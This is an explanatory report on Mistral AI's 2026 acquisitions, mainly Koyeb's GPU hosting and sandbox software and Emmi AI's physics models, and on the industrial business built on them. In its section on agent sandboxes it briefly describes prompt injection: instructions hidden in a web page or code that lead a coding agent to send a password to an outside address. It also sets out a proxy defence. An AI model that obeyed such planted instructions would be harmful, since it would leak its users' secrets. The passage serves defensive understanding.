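# Mistral AI's acquisitions after Arthur Mensch's January 2026 Davos interview

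## Mistral in January 2026 and what Mensch said in Davos

Mistral AI is a French company that develops language models and sells them, mainly to large businesses and governments, along with the software and computing power to run them. Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded it in April 2023, and Mensch is its chief executive. On 22 January 2026, during the World Economic Forum in Davos, Mensch told Bloomberg TV that Mistral was looking at a few opportunities to buy other companies. It had not bought any before then. By the end of November it had announced four purchases: the cloud company Koyeb in February, the physics-simulation company Emmi AI in May, the advertising-tool company Pimento in September and the programming-language company SkipLabs in November. In October there were also reports of a further deal, involving New Material.

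### Models, customers and investors

*French AI champion Mistral isn’t for sale, CEO Mensch says* (Berthelot and Lacqua, 2025) describes the founders as former researchers from Google's DeepMind and from Meta. The company raised $113 million in its first funding round, or seed round, which Fortune (2025) called the largest in European history. According to the timeline accompanying Mistral AI's *Putting frontier AI in everyone's hands*, the first employee joined on 5 June 2023 and the seed round followed eight days later. Mistral released its first model, with about 7 billion parameters, that September and hired its hundredth employee a year later.

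Mistral made its name with open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and run the model on their own machines. (Mensch usually says "open source", a looser term.) With a closed model, the customer sends each query to the developer's servers and depends on the developer to keep answering. With an open-weight model, the customer can do the inference (running the trained model to get answers) wherever it likes, including inside a bank's or a ministry's own data centre. The customer can also alter the parameters to suit its work.

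Since anyone can copy such a model for free, Mistral has to earn money in other ways. In January 2026 Maddyness, a startup news site, listed three sources of income: licences for companies that use Mistral's models, business subscriptions to its chatbot Le Chat, and consumer subscriptions. In Davos, Mensch put more weight on service. He said about a quarter of the business came from customers who wanted to own the technology and control the off switch. The rest came from customers who wanted a model adapted to their needs, and Mistral sent teams to build the finished applications for them. He mentioned HSBC, where Mistral was equipping 200,000 employees, and BNP Paribas. He also said Mistral supplied defence ministries in Europe and Southeast Asia, both directly and through contractors. That same month, France's armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement to run Mistral's models on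 national infrastructure, according to TIME (2026).

Mistral's latest funding round, in September 2025, raised €1.7 billion at a post-money valuation of €11.7 billion, according to Caisse des Dépôts' announcement, *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025). A post-money valuation includes the new money, so the investors valued the existing business at €10 billion and received roughly 14.5% of the company. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises General Catalyst and a16z* (2025) records a post-money valuation of €5.8 billion for the previous round, in June 2024, so Mistral's valuation had doubled in fifteen months.

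The Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print computer chips, led Mistral's September funding round and was also a customer. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in ASML's release that the partnership "goes beyond a traditional vendor-client relationship". Mensch told Bloomberg that Mistral's models were helping detect faults in ASML's machines, which would raise the output of the chipmakers that use them.

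### The Bloomberg interview

Acquisitions took up a few seconds of the almost ten-minute interview. Most of it was about Europe's dependence on American technology, Chinese AI and Mistral's finances. Bloomberg's written report, excerpted in Slashdot's *China Lagging in AI Is a 'Fairy Tale,' Mistral CEO Says*, led with Mensch's remark that China was not behind the West. Mensch also spoke to Axios (2026) in Davos that week. The published account covered how slowly large companies adopt AI and how many countries want an alternative to American and Chinese suppliers, but did not mention acquisitions.

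The presenter ended the interview by remarking that 2026 looked like a big year for AI acquisitions and asking whether Mistral was on the hunt for targets. Mensch would not call it a hunt, but he said Mistral was "in the process of doing a few and looking at a few opportunities". There was no follow-up question.

That wording comes from a machine transcript of the broadcast on Dailymotion and differs from the version most readers saw, which came from the news agency AFP. AFP's story, published by Citizen Digital as *French AI firm Mistral expects Ksh.150 billion in 2026 revenue* (2026), quoted Mensch as saying "we are in the process (of) looking at a few opportunities". It leaves out the words "doing a few". With them, the sentence describes deals already under way as well as a search for more, and the announcement of the Koyeb purchase the next month fits that reading. The transcript may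 be wrong, since it contains other errors (it has Mistral renting "data sensors" where Mensch plainly meant data centres), but its sentence makes better grammatical sense than AFP's, which needed an added word in brackets.

AFP and Maddyness both noted that Mensch named no industry or region for the acquisitions. He also gave no sizes, prices or dates, and did not say whether Mistral would pay in cash or in its own shares.

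Other answers in the interview do show where he wanted the company to grow. He said Mistral was "about to do around a billion in capex spending this year". Capex, or capital expenditure, is money spent on lasting assets, here mostly GPUs, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. The spending was for Mistral Compute, the cloud business launched in June 2025. Over the previous year, Mistral had begun to assemble clusters of these chips and install them in rented data centres. It aimed to combine them with its models and software to compete with cloud providers that already sold all three together.

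Mensch expected models themselves to become free eventually as open ones kept improving, so he thought it risky to spend billions on training when a competitor might give away an equivalent. Mistral would spend enough on research to keep innovating and look for profit in what surrounds the model. He was most enthusiastic about heavy manufacturing, where he thought AI could speed up product development, and he called the field "a bit under explored".

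Mensch did not connect any of this to acquisitions. But a company that expects the price of its core product to fall sharply has good reason to buy what customers will still pay for, and Mistral's first two purchases, Koyeb in cloud software and Emmi AI in engineering simulation, were in the two areas he had promoted. The planned billion euros of capex equalled well over half of what Mistral had raised in September, so unless it borrowed or raised more, large cash purchases would have left less money for chips.

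### What the billion meant

When asked whether he had a revenue goal for the year, Mensch said, "We should cross a billion by the end of the year." He named no currency. AFP reported the figure in euros, but MEXC's *European AI chief says China’s AI capabilities are closer to the US*, reposted from the cryptocurrency site Cryptopolitan, used dollars for both revenue and capital spending.

The best evidence is a fuller statement Mensch made to the *Financial Times* three weeks later. According to The Decoder's *Mistral's revenue grows 20x in one year*, Mistral's annualised revenue run rate had passed $400 million, up from $20 million a year before, and the company was aiming for $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of 2026. In May Mensch said Mistral was still on track for that target, again stated in dollars and as recurring revenue, according to the profile published with *Who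 Controls AI?* (2026). The billion he mentioned in Davos was almost certainly the same target, stated less fully. AFP may have taken its euros from the next exchange, in which the presenter called the planned capital spending "one trillion euros". Mensch corrected the trillion to a billion but did not correct the currency, so the spending figure is more likely to be in euros.

Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is current subscription and contract income scaled up to a year. It can be far larger than the revenue a company books in the same year. If a company signs its only customer on 1 December at €10,000 a month, its ARR at the end of December is €120,000, but its revenue for the year is €10,000.

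For Mistral, the gap between the year-end run rate and the year's revenue would be hundreds of millions of dollars. PYMNTS's *Mistral Pushes EU AI Freedom as Revenues Top $400 Million* explains the run rate as the previous month's sales multiplied by twelve. (It resembles ARR but can include one-off sales, a difference ignored here.) A rate of $400 million in February implies sales of about $33 million in January. A rate of $1 billion in December would require monthly sales of about $83 million. At a constant percentage rate, sales would have to grow just under 9% a month, and 2026 revenue would be roughly $660 million.

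Booking $1 billion within the calendar year would have been much harder. Mistral would have had to increase sales by nearly 16% a month from the same starting point, reaching a run rate of close to $2 billion in December. Reports that it expected "a billion in revenue" in 2026 thus overstated the forecast by about half. The choice of currency matters less, because $1 billion was worth about €870 million at the exchange rate in MEXC's story.

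Even the lower goal was ambitious. According to Maddyness, Mistral had reported €300 million of ARR in September 2025, so it would have to roughly triple that in little more than a year.

### From possible target to buyer

A year earlier, on 21 January 2025, Mensch had told Bloomberg TV in Davos that Mistral was "not for sale". Asked about an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares on a stock exchange, he replied "Of course that's the plan", as Berthelot and Lacqua reported. Many investors regarded Mistral as Europe's best hope of a global AI company, but its American rivals had far more money. OpenAI was valued at $157 billion, and Anthropic was in talks for a $60 billion valuation.

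The remark set off rumours of an imminent listing. In March 2025 Mensch told Fortune he had meant only that Mistral intended to stay independent and that this path would naturally end in an IPO. He said the company was not preparing one. By January 2026 he had put a listing further off, calling it "very, very far away down the road" and saying that the September funding round had left Mistral with plenty of money to carry on.

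Mensch insisted on independence in both interviews, but the means of pursuing it changed. In January 2025 Mistral was valued at €5.8 billion and was opening an office in Singapore to expand in Asia. A year later it had twice the valuation, a cloud business to build and a stated interest in buying companies. It then moved quickly for a first-time buyer. In September, Kitson (2026) counted Pimento as its third purchase of the year in *Mistral makes third acquisition of 2026*.

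### Why an AI company buys another, and how

Buying a company mostly saves time. Mistral could have hired engineers and written its own cloud software or simulation models, but forming a team takes months, and building something customers will rely on often takes years. An acquisition provides both working technology and the people who understand it. In AI the people may be the larger part of the value, since few engineers have experience running models across thousands of chips or training a model to predict how air flows over a wing. Sometimes the buyer wants only the staff and closes the product, which the industry calls an "acqui-hire". A buyer may also want the company's customers, since owning a small supplier that a carmaker already trusts can help it sell to that carmaker.

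Mensch later told CNBC's Arjun Kharpal that Mistral had built its expertise in running GPUs efficiently for customers by buying Koyeb and investing in infrastructure (*Can Europe Build an AI Champion?*, 2026).

None of these benefits is certain. The engineers may leave once they have their money, the software may not fit the buyer's systems, and existing customers may dislike the new owner.

A purchase normally starts with confidential talks. If they go well, the two sides outline terms in a letter of intent, which usually commits neither of them to complete the deal. The buyer's lawyers and engineers then examine the target's accounts, contracts and code. If the target is a software company, they check especially carefully whether it owns the code it sells. The two sides then sign a definitive agreement, a binding contract that fixes the price and the form of payment. The purchase may still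 depend on conditions, such as a regulator's approval or the agreement of key employees to stay. When those conditions are met, the deal closes and ownership passes to the buyer. A small deal can close on the day it is signed, but a larger one may take months. Headlines tend to use "acquires" for both signing and closing, even though the companies remain separate and the purchase can still fail until it closes.

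The buyer can pay in cash, its own shares or both. Mistral is not publicly traded, so its latest funding round is the natural guide to what its shares are worth. At a valuation of €11.7 billion, a €10 million purchase paid entirely in new shares would dilute the existing owners by less than 0.1%. The dilution would be about half that after September 2026, when Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* announced a round at a valuation of more than €21 billion.

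Mensch's phrase "in the process of doing a few" could describe any stage before an acquisition closes. On 22 January, he may have had a signed contract or only a promising conversation.

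## Koyeb: software for running AI in Mistral's cloud

On 17 February 2026, twenty-six days after the interview, Mistral announced its first acquisition. It had signed a definitive agreement to buy Koyeb, a small Paris company whose software lets developers run applications in the cloud without managing servers. The companies did not disclose the price, so only outside estimates exist. SiliconANGLE's *Mistral AI acquires AI infrastructure startup Koyeb* (2026) described the purchase as already made, but Koyeb (2026) told customers that the deal still depended on closing conditions.

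Yann Leger, Edouard Bonlieu and Bastien Chatelard founded Koyeb in 2020, according to AlgeriaTech News' *The Acquisition That Signals a Shift*. All three had been executives at Scaleway, the cloud provider of the French telecoms group Iliad. According to Koyeb's announcement, after ten years of running large cloud platforms they saw that ordinary computing capacity was becoming a commodity, while high-performance platforms remained complex and expensive to operate. Koyeb raised $7 million in 2023 from investors including Samsung Next.

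Koyeb's team probably had 16 people. AlgeriaTech News counts 13 employees plus the three founders, and SiliconANGLE also refers to a 16-person team, but Techzine's *Mistral AI secures its first acquisition with Koyeb* gives 13 employees including the founders. Either figure is small compared with the 1,000 people Mistral employed by May, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Vibe, expands into industrial AI* (2026).

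### From a developer's code to a running service

At the time of the sale, Koyeb ran tens of thousands of applications on bare-metal servers in ten locations around the world. "Bare metal" means whole physical machines, with no other cloud company's software between Koyeb and the hardware. Koyeb's product was serverless hosting, in which the hosting company chooses, starts, repairs and stops the servers, and the developer deals only with the program.

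A developer uploads code or a container, a package holding a program and everything it needs to run. To offer an AI model, the developer packages it with an inference engine, the program that loads the model's parameters and answers queries. Koyeb's *AI Inference* lists several engines, including the widely used vLLM. Koyeb's software then finds a server with a suitable processor. A website or an agent can usually run on a CPU, a general-purpose processor, but a language model normally needs one or more GPUs. Koyeb offered up to eight GPUs in a single installation.

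On that server, the software starts a virtual machine, an imitation of a computer with its own operating system. Several customers can then share one server without reading each other's data. Koyeb originally used Firecracker, a virtual-machine program from Amazon, but could not make it work with GPUs and replaced it with Cloud Hypervisor. The change gave Koyeb one system for every kind of processor. Without GPU support, the company would have had much less to offer Mistral, whose cloud consists mainly of GPUs.

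Once the service is running, Koyeb monitors its traffic. Autoscaling starts more copies of the service when requests increase and removes some when they fall. Scale-to-zero removes even the last copy when nobody is using the service. According to *Scale-to-Zero*, a page of Koyeb's user manual, this happens by default after five minutes with no traffic, no open connections and nothing new installed by the developer. Customers on the higher plans can extend the wait to 6 or 12 hours.

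Koyeb's engineering post *Scale-to-Zero* (2025) explains how the company detects and pauses idle services. A small program in each server's operating system counts the packets of data arriving for each service. When the count stops rising for long enough, a second program saves the full state of the service's virtual machine to disk, as a snapshot, and pauses the machine. Hosting systems also send every service regular test requests to check that it still works. These would keep every service running, so Koyeb marks them and leaves them out of the count. A paused service cannot answer the tests, and the hosting system would normally treat it as crashed and restart it, so Koyeb has a dummy server reply in its place.

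When a real request arrives, the software restores the snapshot. The first packet goes unanswered because the machine is not yet running, but the sender's computer automatically resends it, as it does with any lost packet, and by then the service is ready. The restart takes about 200 milliseconds.

Koyeb could do this only on CPUs. A GPU has its own memory, which holds the model's parameters during inference, and in August 2025 Koyeb's engineers were still working on ways to save and restore it. A year later, the manual still listed the fast restart only for CPUs. A GPU service must start a new virtual machine, which takes one to five seconds according to Koyeb (2024), and then load its model. SiliconANGLE reported that Koyeb could relaunch workloads in under 200 milliseconds, and Koyeb advertised the same speed for its inference service, but neither mentioned that the figure excludes GPUs,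 the processors that matter most to Mistral.

### What an idle GPU costs

If a company rents a GPU for €3 an hour (an assumed price) and leaves it on around the clock, it costs €72 a day. If the model it runs is busy for two hours a day, €66 of that is for hours when the model is idle.

With scale-to-zero, the saving depends on when the two busy hours fall. The table below assumes that the company pays for the five-minute idle period and for restarts. It also assumes that each restart takes 35 seconds, with five to start the virtual machine and 30 to load the model. The 30 seconds is a guess, since loading time varies with the model's size.

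| Use of the GPU | Time paid for per day | Cost per day | Restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | 24 hours | €72.00 | 0 |
| Scale-to-zero, one two-hour session | 2 hours 6 minutes | €6.28 | 1 |
| Scale-to-zero, five minutes of work every hour | 4 hours 14 minutes | €12.70 | 24 |
| Scale-to-zero, 20 seconds of work every four minutes | 24 hours | €72.00 | 0 |

In the last case the company saves nothing. Requests arrive every four minutes, so the five-minute idle period never runs out and the GPU stays on, although it does no work for 22 hours a day. With five minutes of work every hour, the company saves more than 80%, but the first query each hour takes 35 seconds longer to answer. For machine-learning services that are slow to start, the manual suggests a longer idle period, which reduces the delays but raises the bill.

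Koyeb also planned to charge for the fast restart on CPUs. Once the trial period ended, a paused service would cost 15% of the normal rate (Koyeb, 2025).

Mistral, by contrast, has to pay for its chips whether or not anyone uses them, so switching off a customer's idle service only helps if Mistral can give the GPU to someone else. Twelve customers who each needed two hours a day, at different times, could in principle share one chip. In practice most would want it during office hours, but training jobs can fill the nights. At Mistral's conference in May, Lacroix, who heads technology, said computing was becoming "supply constrained". A shortage makes software that gets more work out of each GPU more valuable.

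### Why agents need sandboxes

Koyeb had recently added a service for running sandboxes, isolated environments where a program can reach only what its owner allows. Koyeb designed the sandboxes for AI agents and advertised that an application could launch thousands of agents a day.

A coding agent such as Mistral's Vibe writes a program, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again, often several times before anyone looks at the result. On a programmer's computer, it may have the same access as the programmer, including to private files and passwords, so one mistaken command can delete a folder. An attacker can also hide instructions in a web page or shared code, and an agent that reads them may follow them, for instance by sending a password to an outside address.

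Docker (2026), which makes tools for packaging software, published a guide to running Vibe more safely. Vibe runs inside a small virtual machine, and its outgoing traffic passes through a proxy, a program on the user's computer that enforces the user's rules about which sites Vibe may contact. The proxy also holds the secret key for Mistral's models. Vibe receives only a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real key as a request leaves. An attacker who takes control of Vibe can still ruin the files inside the virtual machine but cannot steal the key, because it isn't stored there.

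According to the guide, Vibe's users could get sandboxes from other suppliers. Mistral also had a similar feature for its coding models and wanted Koyeb's technology to improve it. Koyeb's advantage was running sandboxes in large numbers. A cloud that runs thousands of agents a day has to create and delete virtual machines within seconds, whereas a machine that takes a minute to start on a laptop is just a nuisance.

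### What Mistral Compute had and what it lacked

Mistral promised that Mistral Compute would offer everything from bare-metal servers to a fully managed platform when it launched the service. Mistral AI's *Mistral Compute* (2025) argued that AI infrastructure should not belong only to "two or three powerful companies" and named ten launch partners, including BNP Paribas, Orange and Thales.

By the time of the Koyeb deal, Mistral had much of the hardware for a first site. Koyeb's announcement mentions 40 megawatts (MW) of data-centre capacity and 18,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs "as a starting point". The industry measures data centres in megawatts because the power supply limits how many chips they can run. The 40 MW works out at about 2.2 kilowatts per GPU, including cooling and the rest of the servers. Mistral had been training its models at the site, in Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris,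 since early 2026, according to VentureBeat. In June, ChatAI's *Mistral Brings New AI Infrastructure Online as France Expands Its AI Footprint* (2026) reported that all 18,000 chips were running and gave the site's capacity as 44 MW.

Mistral had also just announced a €1.2 billion investment in data centres in Sweden, as The Next Web's *Mistral AI buys cloud startup Koyeb* noted. Mistral planned to develop the Swedish site, in Borlänge, through 2027 and equip it with Vera Rubin chips, Nvidia's next generation after Blackwell.

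But Mistral Compute had no outside customers yet. According to the timeline in Mistral AI's *The frontier AI cloud*, the first server racks arrived in July 2025, an early test version of the software was running in December, and the first outside customers joined in March 2026, the month Koyeb's team was due to start.

Mistral already knew how to train its own models and serve them to millions of users, but renting computers to other companies poses different problems. Mistral has to run programs it has never seen and keep different customers' programs separate. Those programs may need anything from one chip for a few minutes to hundreds of chips for weeks, and each customer expects a bill for exactly what it used. Koyeb had spent about five years on these problems, and Lacroix said its product and expertise would help in "building a true AI Cloud".

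The other gap was in installations on customers' own servers. Mistral later wrote that most of its customers ran its models in their own data centres and cloud environments. A bank with a few dozen GPUs and many departments has Mistral's problem on a smaller scale, because the fraud team's GPUs may sit idle while the legal department waits for capacity. Mistral expected Koyeb to help it run models on customers' hardware and use the GPUs more efficiently. Koyeb's software already ran directly on physical servers and worked with several kinds of processor, so it was probably easier to move into a bank's data centre than software written for one company's cloud. The announcements gave no figure for the expected improvement.

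### What became of Koyeb

The sale affected Koyeb's smallest users first. The company announced that it would soon close its free Starter plan to new users, who would have to choose a paid plan, though organisations already on the Starter plan could keep it. It said that a free tier takes a lot of work to sustain and that it wanted to focus on customers on the Pro plan and above. A free plan is a cheap way for an independent hosting company to attract developers, but Mistral had less need of one because it sells mostly to large organisations.

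Little changed at first for paying customers, who kept their plans, support contacts and Koyeb billing, and did not need a Mistral account. In its FAQ, Koyeb answered "Not immediately" when asked whether customer data would go to Mistral.

The platform was to become "a core component of Mistral Compute" over the following months, with the entire team working on it. In May VentureBeat reported that Mistral had integrated Koyeb into Mistral Studio, its platform for building AI applications, to support both hosted and on-premises use. Mistral AI's *Build Enterprise Agents, Workflows & Apps in Mistral Studio* describes a later release that lets customers deploy agents and applications in a public cloud, in a private section of one, or on their own premises. Mensch told CNBC that buying Koyeb had helped Mistral learn to run GPUs efficiently, which also suggests that Mistral put the team to use,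 though he is unlikely to be neutral about his own company's purchase.

Koyeb's original service remained, and in August 2026 its manual was still online under the Koyeb name, with a banner announcing that Koyeb "is joining Mistral AI". Mistral seems to have absorbed Koyeb's engineers and technology faster than the brand.

### Regional inference and other developers' models

On 11 August 2026, Mistral announced in *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) that customers could now choose whether their queries ran in Europe or the United States. The regional guarantee has an exception for "limited, safeguarded transfers" to subcontractors elsewhere. Mistral also introduced a priority service, still in preview, with a contractual commitment to availability. The product page lists that commitment as 99.9%, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime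 in a 30-day month.

In the same announcement, Mistral opened its platform to other developers' open-weight models, starting with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mistral runs its own copy, so a European customer can use GLM without sending queries to China. Mistral reasoned that customers now combine several models and would rather run them all in one place. The move also fits Mensch's expectation in Davos that models would become free, since Mistral can charge for the computing no matter who developed the model.

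Mistral's selection of outside models was still small in November, when Journal du Net's *OVH, Scaleway, Mistral... Comparatif des inférenceurs souverains d'IA* (2026) compared four French providers. Of the seven outside model families it covered, Scaleway hosted six, Cloud Temple five, OVHcloud three and Mistral two (GLM and DeepSeek). Mistral did not offer Alibaba's Qwen, which Journal du Net named with GLM as a favourite of many IT directors. It was the only one of the four to offer Mistral's proprietary models, but customers who wanted only its open-weight models could get them from any of the other three.

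It is hard to tell how much of this came from Koyeb. Neither Mistral's August announcement nor its product page mentions Koyeb. Its engineers very likely contributed, because Koyeb had offered a similar service before the sale, running customers' chosen models on standard engines and adding copies as traffic rose, and its team had been due to spend the five months before the launch on Mistral Compute. But Mistral could have hosted GLM without them, since the engines are freely available. Regional processing and guaranteed availability also depend on data centres in the right places and spare chips, which Koyeb did not bring.

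### New data centres and the Microsoft agreement

Buying Koyeb had no visible effect on Mistral's data-centre plans. Mistral had launched Mistral Compute eight months before the purchase, and it paid for the expansion partly with borrowed money. In May it announced a 10 MW site for inference at Les Ulis, south of Paris, due to open in the third quarter. A few days later, Alsop (2026) reported in *Mistral AI leverages Digital Realty to expand its AI services across Europe* that the data-centre company Digital Realty would host a 10 MW Mistral cluster at its Paris South campus, which is probably the same project.

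Mistral's larger goals are 200 MW of capacity by the end of 2027 and 1 gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW, by 2030. The 2030 goal is 25 times Mistral's starting capacity. Separately, IO+'s *Why Mistral's $830M raise is a win for European autonomy* describes a 1.4 GW campus that Mistral plans to build in France with Nvidia and MGX, an investment fund from the United Arab Emirates.

Mistral began selling computing capacity in advance to help get it built. Customers commit to several years of spending and receive "European Compute Units", which they can use for any product on Mistral Compute. The first five buyers were ASML, the travel-technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, Caisse des Dépôts and the shipping group CMA CGM, according to *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026). Such contracts make a data centre easier to finance because lenders can see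 who will pay for it, but buyers risk getting their capacity late.

Three weeks earlier, on 21 July, Mistral had announced a much bigger customer, Microsoft, which would use Mistral's GPU infrastructure in Europe under a "multibillion dollar" agreement. The deal was meant to add capacity for AI development and support Microsoft's own cloud and AI services, according to the joint statement quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Bets Big on AI, Signs Multi-Billion-Dollar Pact With Mistral* (2026). A press release carried by the Australian news agency AAP adds that Mistral would draw on thousands of Vera Rubin GPUs. The companies did not disclose the exact terms or the amount of computing, according to *Microsoft, Mistral AI Sign Multibillion-Dollar Deal to Bolster European Cloud Infrastructure*. Landauro and Howcroft's *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*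 reported that Microsoft did not take part in Mistral's September funding round.

Nothing in the published terms connects this agreement with Koyeb. Microsoft was short of chips, electricity and buildings in Europe, but it has its own cloud software and would presumably run its own systems on the rented GPUs, as it does in other leased facilities. The deal gives Mistral income and a reason to build more data centres, but it fits oddly with Mistral's case for independence from American providers. A European company that buys Microsoft's services may now have its data processed in a Mistral data centre, but its contract is still with Microsoft.

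### A narrower cloud than Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's

Two analysts quoted the day after the announcement doubted that Koyeb would let Mistral rival the largest cloud companies. The article quoting them was reposted as longform.social's *Mistral AI deepens compute ambitions with Koyeb acquisition* (2026). Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research thought Koyeb was important because Mistral's capital spending was modest next to those companies' and it needed to make inference cheaper. But he called it "unlikely at this point" that Mistral could compete with them in general-purpose inference. Prabhu Ram of Cybermedia Research expected the purchase to appeal to regulated companies that want to combine a cloud with their own servers, but he thought Mistral trailed in access to GPUs, cost efficiency, execution and the range of products around its cloud.

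Koyeb added one layer to Mistral's cloud, the software that places and scales applications. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out databases, storage, security tools and hundreds of other services, and many companies already keep their data with them. A customer that moves its AI to Mistral may still need another provider for many of these services, and moving data between the two takes time and money.

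Mistral argues that it does not need to match that range. At the May conference, Mensch said an AI provider has to "own the full stack" to deploy AI in large companies, meaning the models, the computing they run on and the products built with them. Lacroix added that owning the hardware secured capacity for Mistral and its customers and gave them early access to new chips. For a ministry or bank worried about depending on an American supplier, control may matter more than a long list of services. Mistral has not asked customers to give up the large clouds and has continued to offer its models through them.

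This is a good argument for a specialised cloud, and the advance orders from ASML and the others suggest that some large companies accept it. It is a weaker answer to Ram's point about cost. Mistral buys its GPUs from Nvidia, as the hyperscalers do, but in much smaller numbers, so it has to make up the difference by keeping them busier, which Koyeb's software can help with, or by charging more for control.

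## Emmi AI: the purchase and the industrial business built on it

On 19 May 2026, three months after the Koyeb deal, Mistral announced its second purchase, the Austrian company Emmi AI. Emmi develops physics AI, models that learn from the results of physics simulations and then predict directly from a design how air will flow around it or how its metal will bend. These models give results in seconds, whereas a conventional simulation can take hours or weeks. Mistral told Reuters that the AI industry had overlooked engineering and manufacturing, echoing Mensch's remarks in Davos (Marchandon and Howcroft). The companies did not disclose the price, which later reports put at up to €330 million.

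Reuters wrote that Mistral had acquired Emmi, but Mistral (2026) announced only a definitive agreement to do so. (Mistral's posts date the news to 22 or 23 May. Emmi and Reuters both published it on the 19th, as did a Latvian state agency, LIAA, in *Mistral AI acquires Latvian-co-founded physics AI platform Emmi AI* (2026).)

### A spin-off from Linz

Emmi was founded in Linz in December 2024, according to its own pages, though reports have disagreed about both the date and the place. Its chief scientist, Johannes Brandstetter (2026), gives the date in *Building the Frontier Lab for Industrial Engineering* and names Dennis Just and Miks Mikelsons as his co-founders. Emmi AI (2026) names Linz and says its team worked in Austria, Germany and Lithuania. The law firm DORDA, which advised Emmi on the sale, also calls it a Linz company. Reuters called it "Vienna-based", and others repeated this,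 including The Next Web in *Mistral buys Vienna’s Emmi AI to put physics into its industrial pitch* (2026).

Emmi came out of Johannes Kepler University Linz and the Austrian AI company NXAI, according to The Next Web's *Mistral launches Industrial Engineering AI with Airbus, BMW and EDF*. NXAI had its own lawyers on the selling side of the deal, so it presumably still held a stake in Emmi.

In April 2025 Emmi raised €15 million from 3VC, Speedinvest, Serena and PUSH. Emmi described this as the largest seed round ever for an Austrian start-up. The investors sold thirteen months later, when the company had more than 30 researchers and engineers.

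### Why Mistral did not build its own

Physics AI needs different skills from the ones Mistral had. Mistral (2026) stressed that physics models are designed, trained and tested differently from language models, and are not just language models fed with simulation data. A language model predicts the next piece of a text, while a physics model may have to predict pressure or stress at millions of points on an object. Developers of physics models must also be able to tell when a plausible-looking answer breaks the laws of physics. Mistral would have had to recruit people with these skills one by one, whereas Emmi's staff already worked together.

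Brandstetter said that Mistral lacked Emmi's expertise, that rivals were pursuing similar ideas, and that the decision came ten days after he met Mensch. As a founder who has just sold his company, he has an interest in presenting its skills as scarce and the buyer as keen. The decision can hardly have been more than an agreement in principle, because DORDA lists eight advisory firms on the deal and Mikelsons recalled "countless late night iterations". It is also unclear from Brandstetter's account whether Emmi was already one of the opportunities Mensch had in mind in January.

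Brandstetter's point about expertise is easier to check. Eight days after the announcement, Mistral published a list of the research behind its physics AI, *Physics AI research that’s shaping the industry* (2026). All seven entries came from Emmi's side, and two appeared before Emmi existed. By then Brandstetter had spent more than six years using neural networks to solve the equations that describe how fluids flow and structures bend.

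Emmi lacked scale. Brandstetter said Mistral would provide computing power and large corporate customers, among other things. The crash model Mistral released in December illustrates the computing involved. Generating its training data took about 12 million core-hours, according to Razzaq (2026), in *Mistral AI Releases Crashtral, a 1.5B Crash Simulation Foundation Model*. A cluster with 1,000 processor cores would need about 500 days to do that.

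### Offices in Linz and Munich

Mistral divided the Emmi staff between its Science team, which does research, and its Applied AI team, which works with customers. The staff were due to move in May. Linz became an official Mistral office alongside Paris, London, Amsterdam, Munich, San Francisco and Singapore, and Mistral promised to hire more people locally.

In September Mistral turned Munich into a hub for physics and industrial AI. *Hallo, Deutschland!* (2026), Mistral's announcement of the hub, confirms that more than 30 people had joined from Emmi, though that figure does not show how many had stayed. Mistral also began a research partnership with the Technical University of Munich, whose wind tunnels it will use to develop digital twins for car aerodynamics. A digital twin is a virtual copy of a physical object that follows the object's behaviour. These twins are meant to combine live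 measurements from the tunnel with simulations run in advance.

Brandstetter, at least, was still at Mistral in December, as vice president of AI for engineering.

### The product launched in Paris

On 28 May, nine days after announcing the purchase, Mistral launched Mistral for Industrial Engineering at its first annual conference, in Paris. Mistral's *AI Now Summit 2026* (2026) describes the offering as combining physics models, engineering expertise and robotics. Customers also get language models, tools for training models on their own data, AI agents, private computing and help from Mistral's engineers.

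Mistral proposes to use the physics models to test designs for a product, such as a wing or a motor, to test the moulds and machine settings that will produce it, and to predict faults from sensor data once it is running. Its longer-term idea is for engineers to state what they want and check the result, while software does the work in between. To design a lighter car door, an agent might generate thousands of variants and use a physics model to rule out the weak ones. A conventional simulation program, or solver, would then check the few that remained, since Mistral says solvers are still necessary for verification and unusual cases.

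Nine days is too short to develop a product from newly bought technology, so Mistral must have packaged Emmi's existing models with its own for the launch. Some of the customers it presented there had been working with Mistral for much longer.

### What the customers signed up for

The Next Web listed Airbus, BMW, EDF and the shipping group CMA CGM as launch customers. Mistral's post on the conference lists Airbus, BMW and ASML under the industrial product and does not mention EDF or CMA CGM.

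The Airbus agreement is the broadest. Airbus is buying licences for all of Mistral's products and gets access to its researchers and some influence over what it develops next (Airbus, 2026). The agreement lasts five years, according to Quartz (2026). Airbus listed four "potential areas for collaboration": producing technical documents, engineering and design, AI on board aircraft and spacecraft, and defence work. Simulation comes under engineering and design, where Airbus mentions optimising aircraft parts. Some of the work had begun, but Airbus did not specify which or mention Emmi. The Next Web went further and called Airbus a customer for the "engineering-simulation tier". Emmi has relevant experience. In December 2025 its researchers published a dataset of about 30,000 simulations of three-dimensional wings near the speed of sound, roughly the speed at which airliners cruise.

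It isn't clear that BMW's crash project uses Emmi's kind of model. BMW runs thousands of virtual crash tests a week and has accumulated more than a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of results (Fischer, *BMW Group and Mistral AI advance AI in crash simulation*). With Mistral, it is training what it calls a Large Industry Model on this archive. BMW Group (2026) says the goal is to analyse the data faster, for example by finding where a structure absorbs energy or which anomalies deserve a closer look. Tarmac Life's *BMW is teaching AI how cars crash* describes a demonstration of Crash Intelligence, an assistant that answers engineers' questions in ordinary language and retrieves the relevant simulations. That is closer to a language model with access to crash data than to a model that predicts what happens in a crash. Auffray's *Sur l’IA industrielle, BMW repense l’analyse des crash tests* also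 describes a model specialised in analysis, and says BMW hopes to follow it with uses in aerodynamics, robotics and production.

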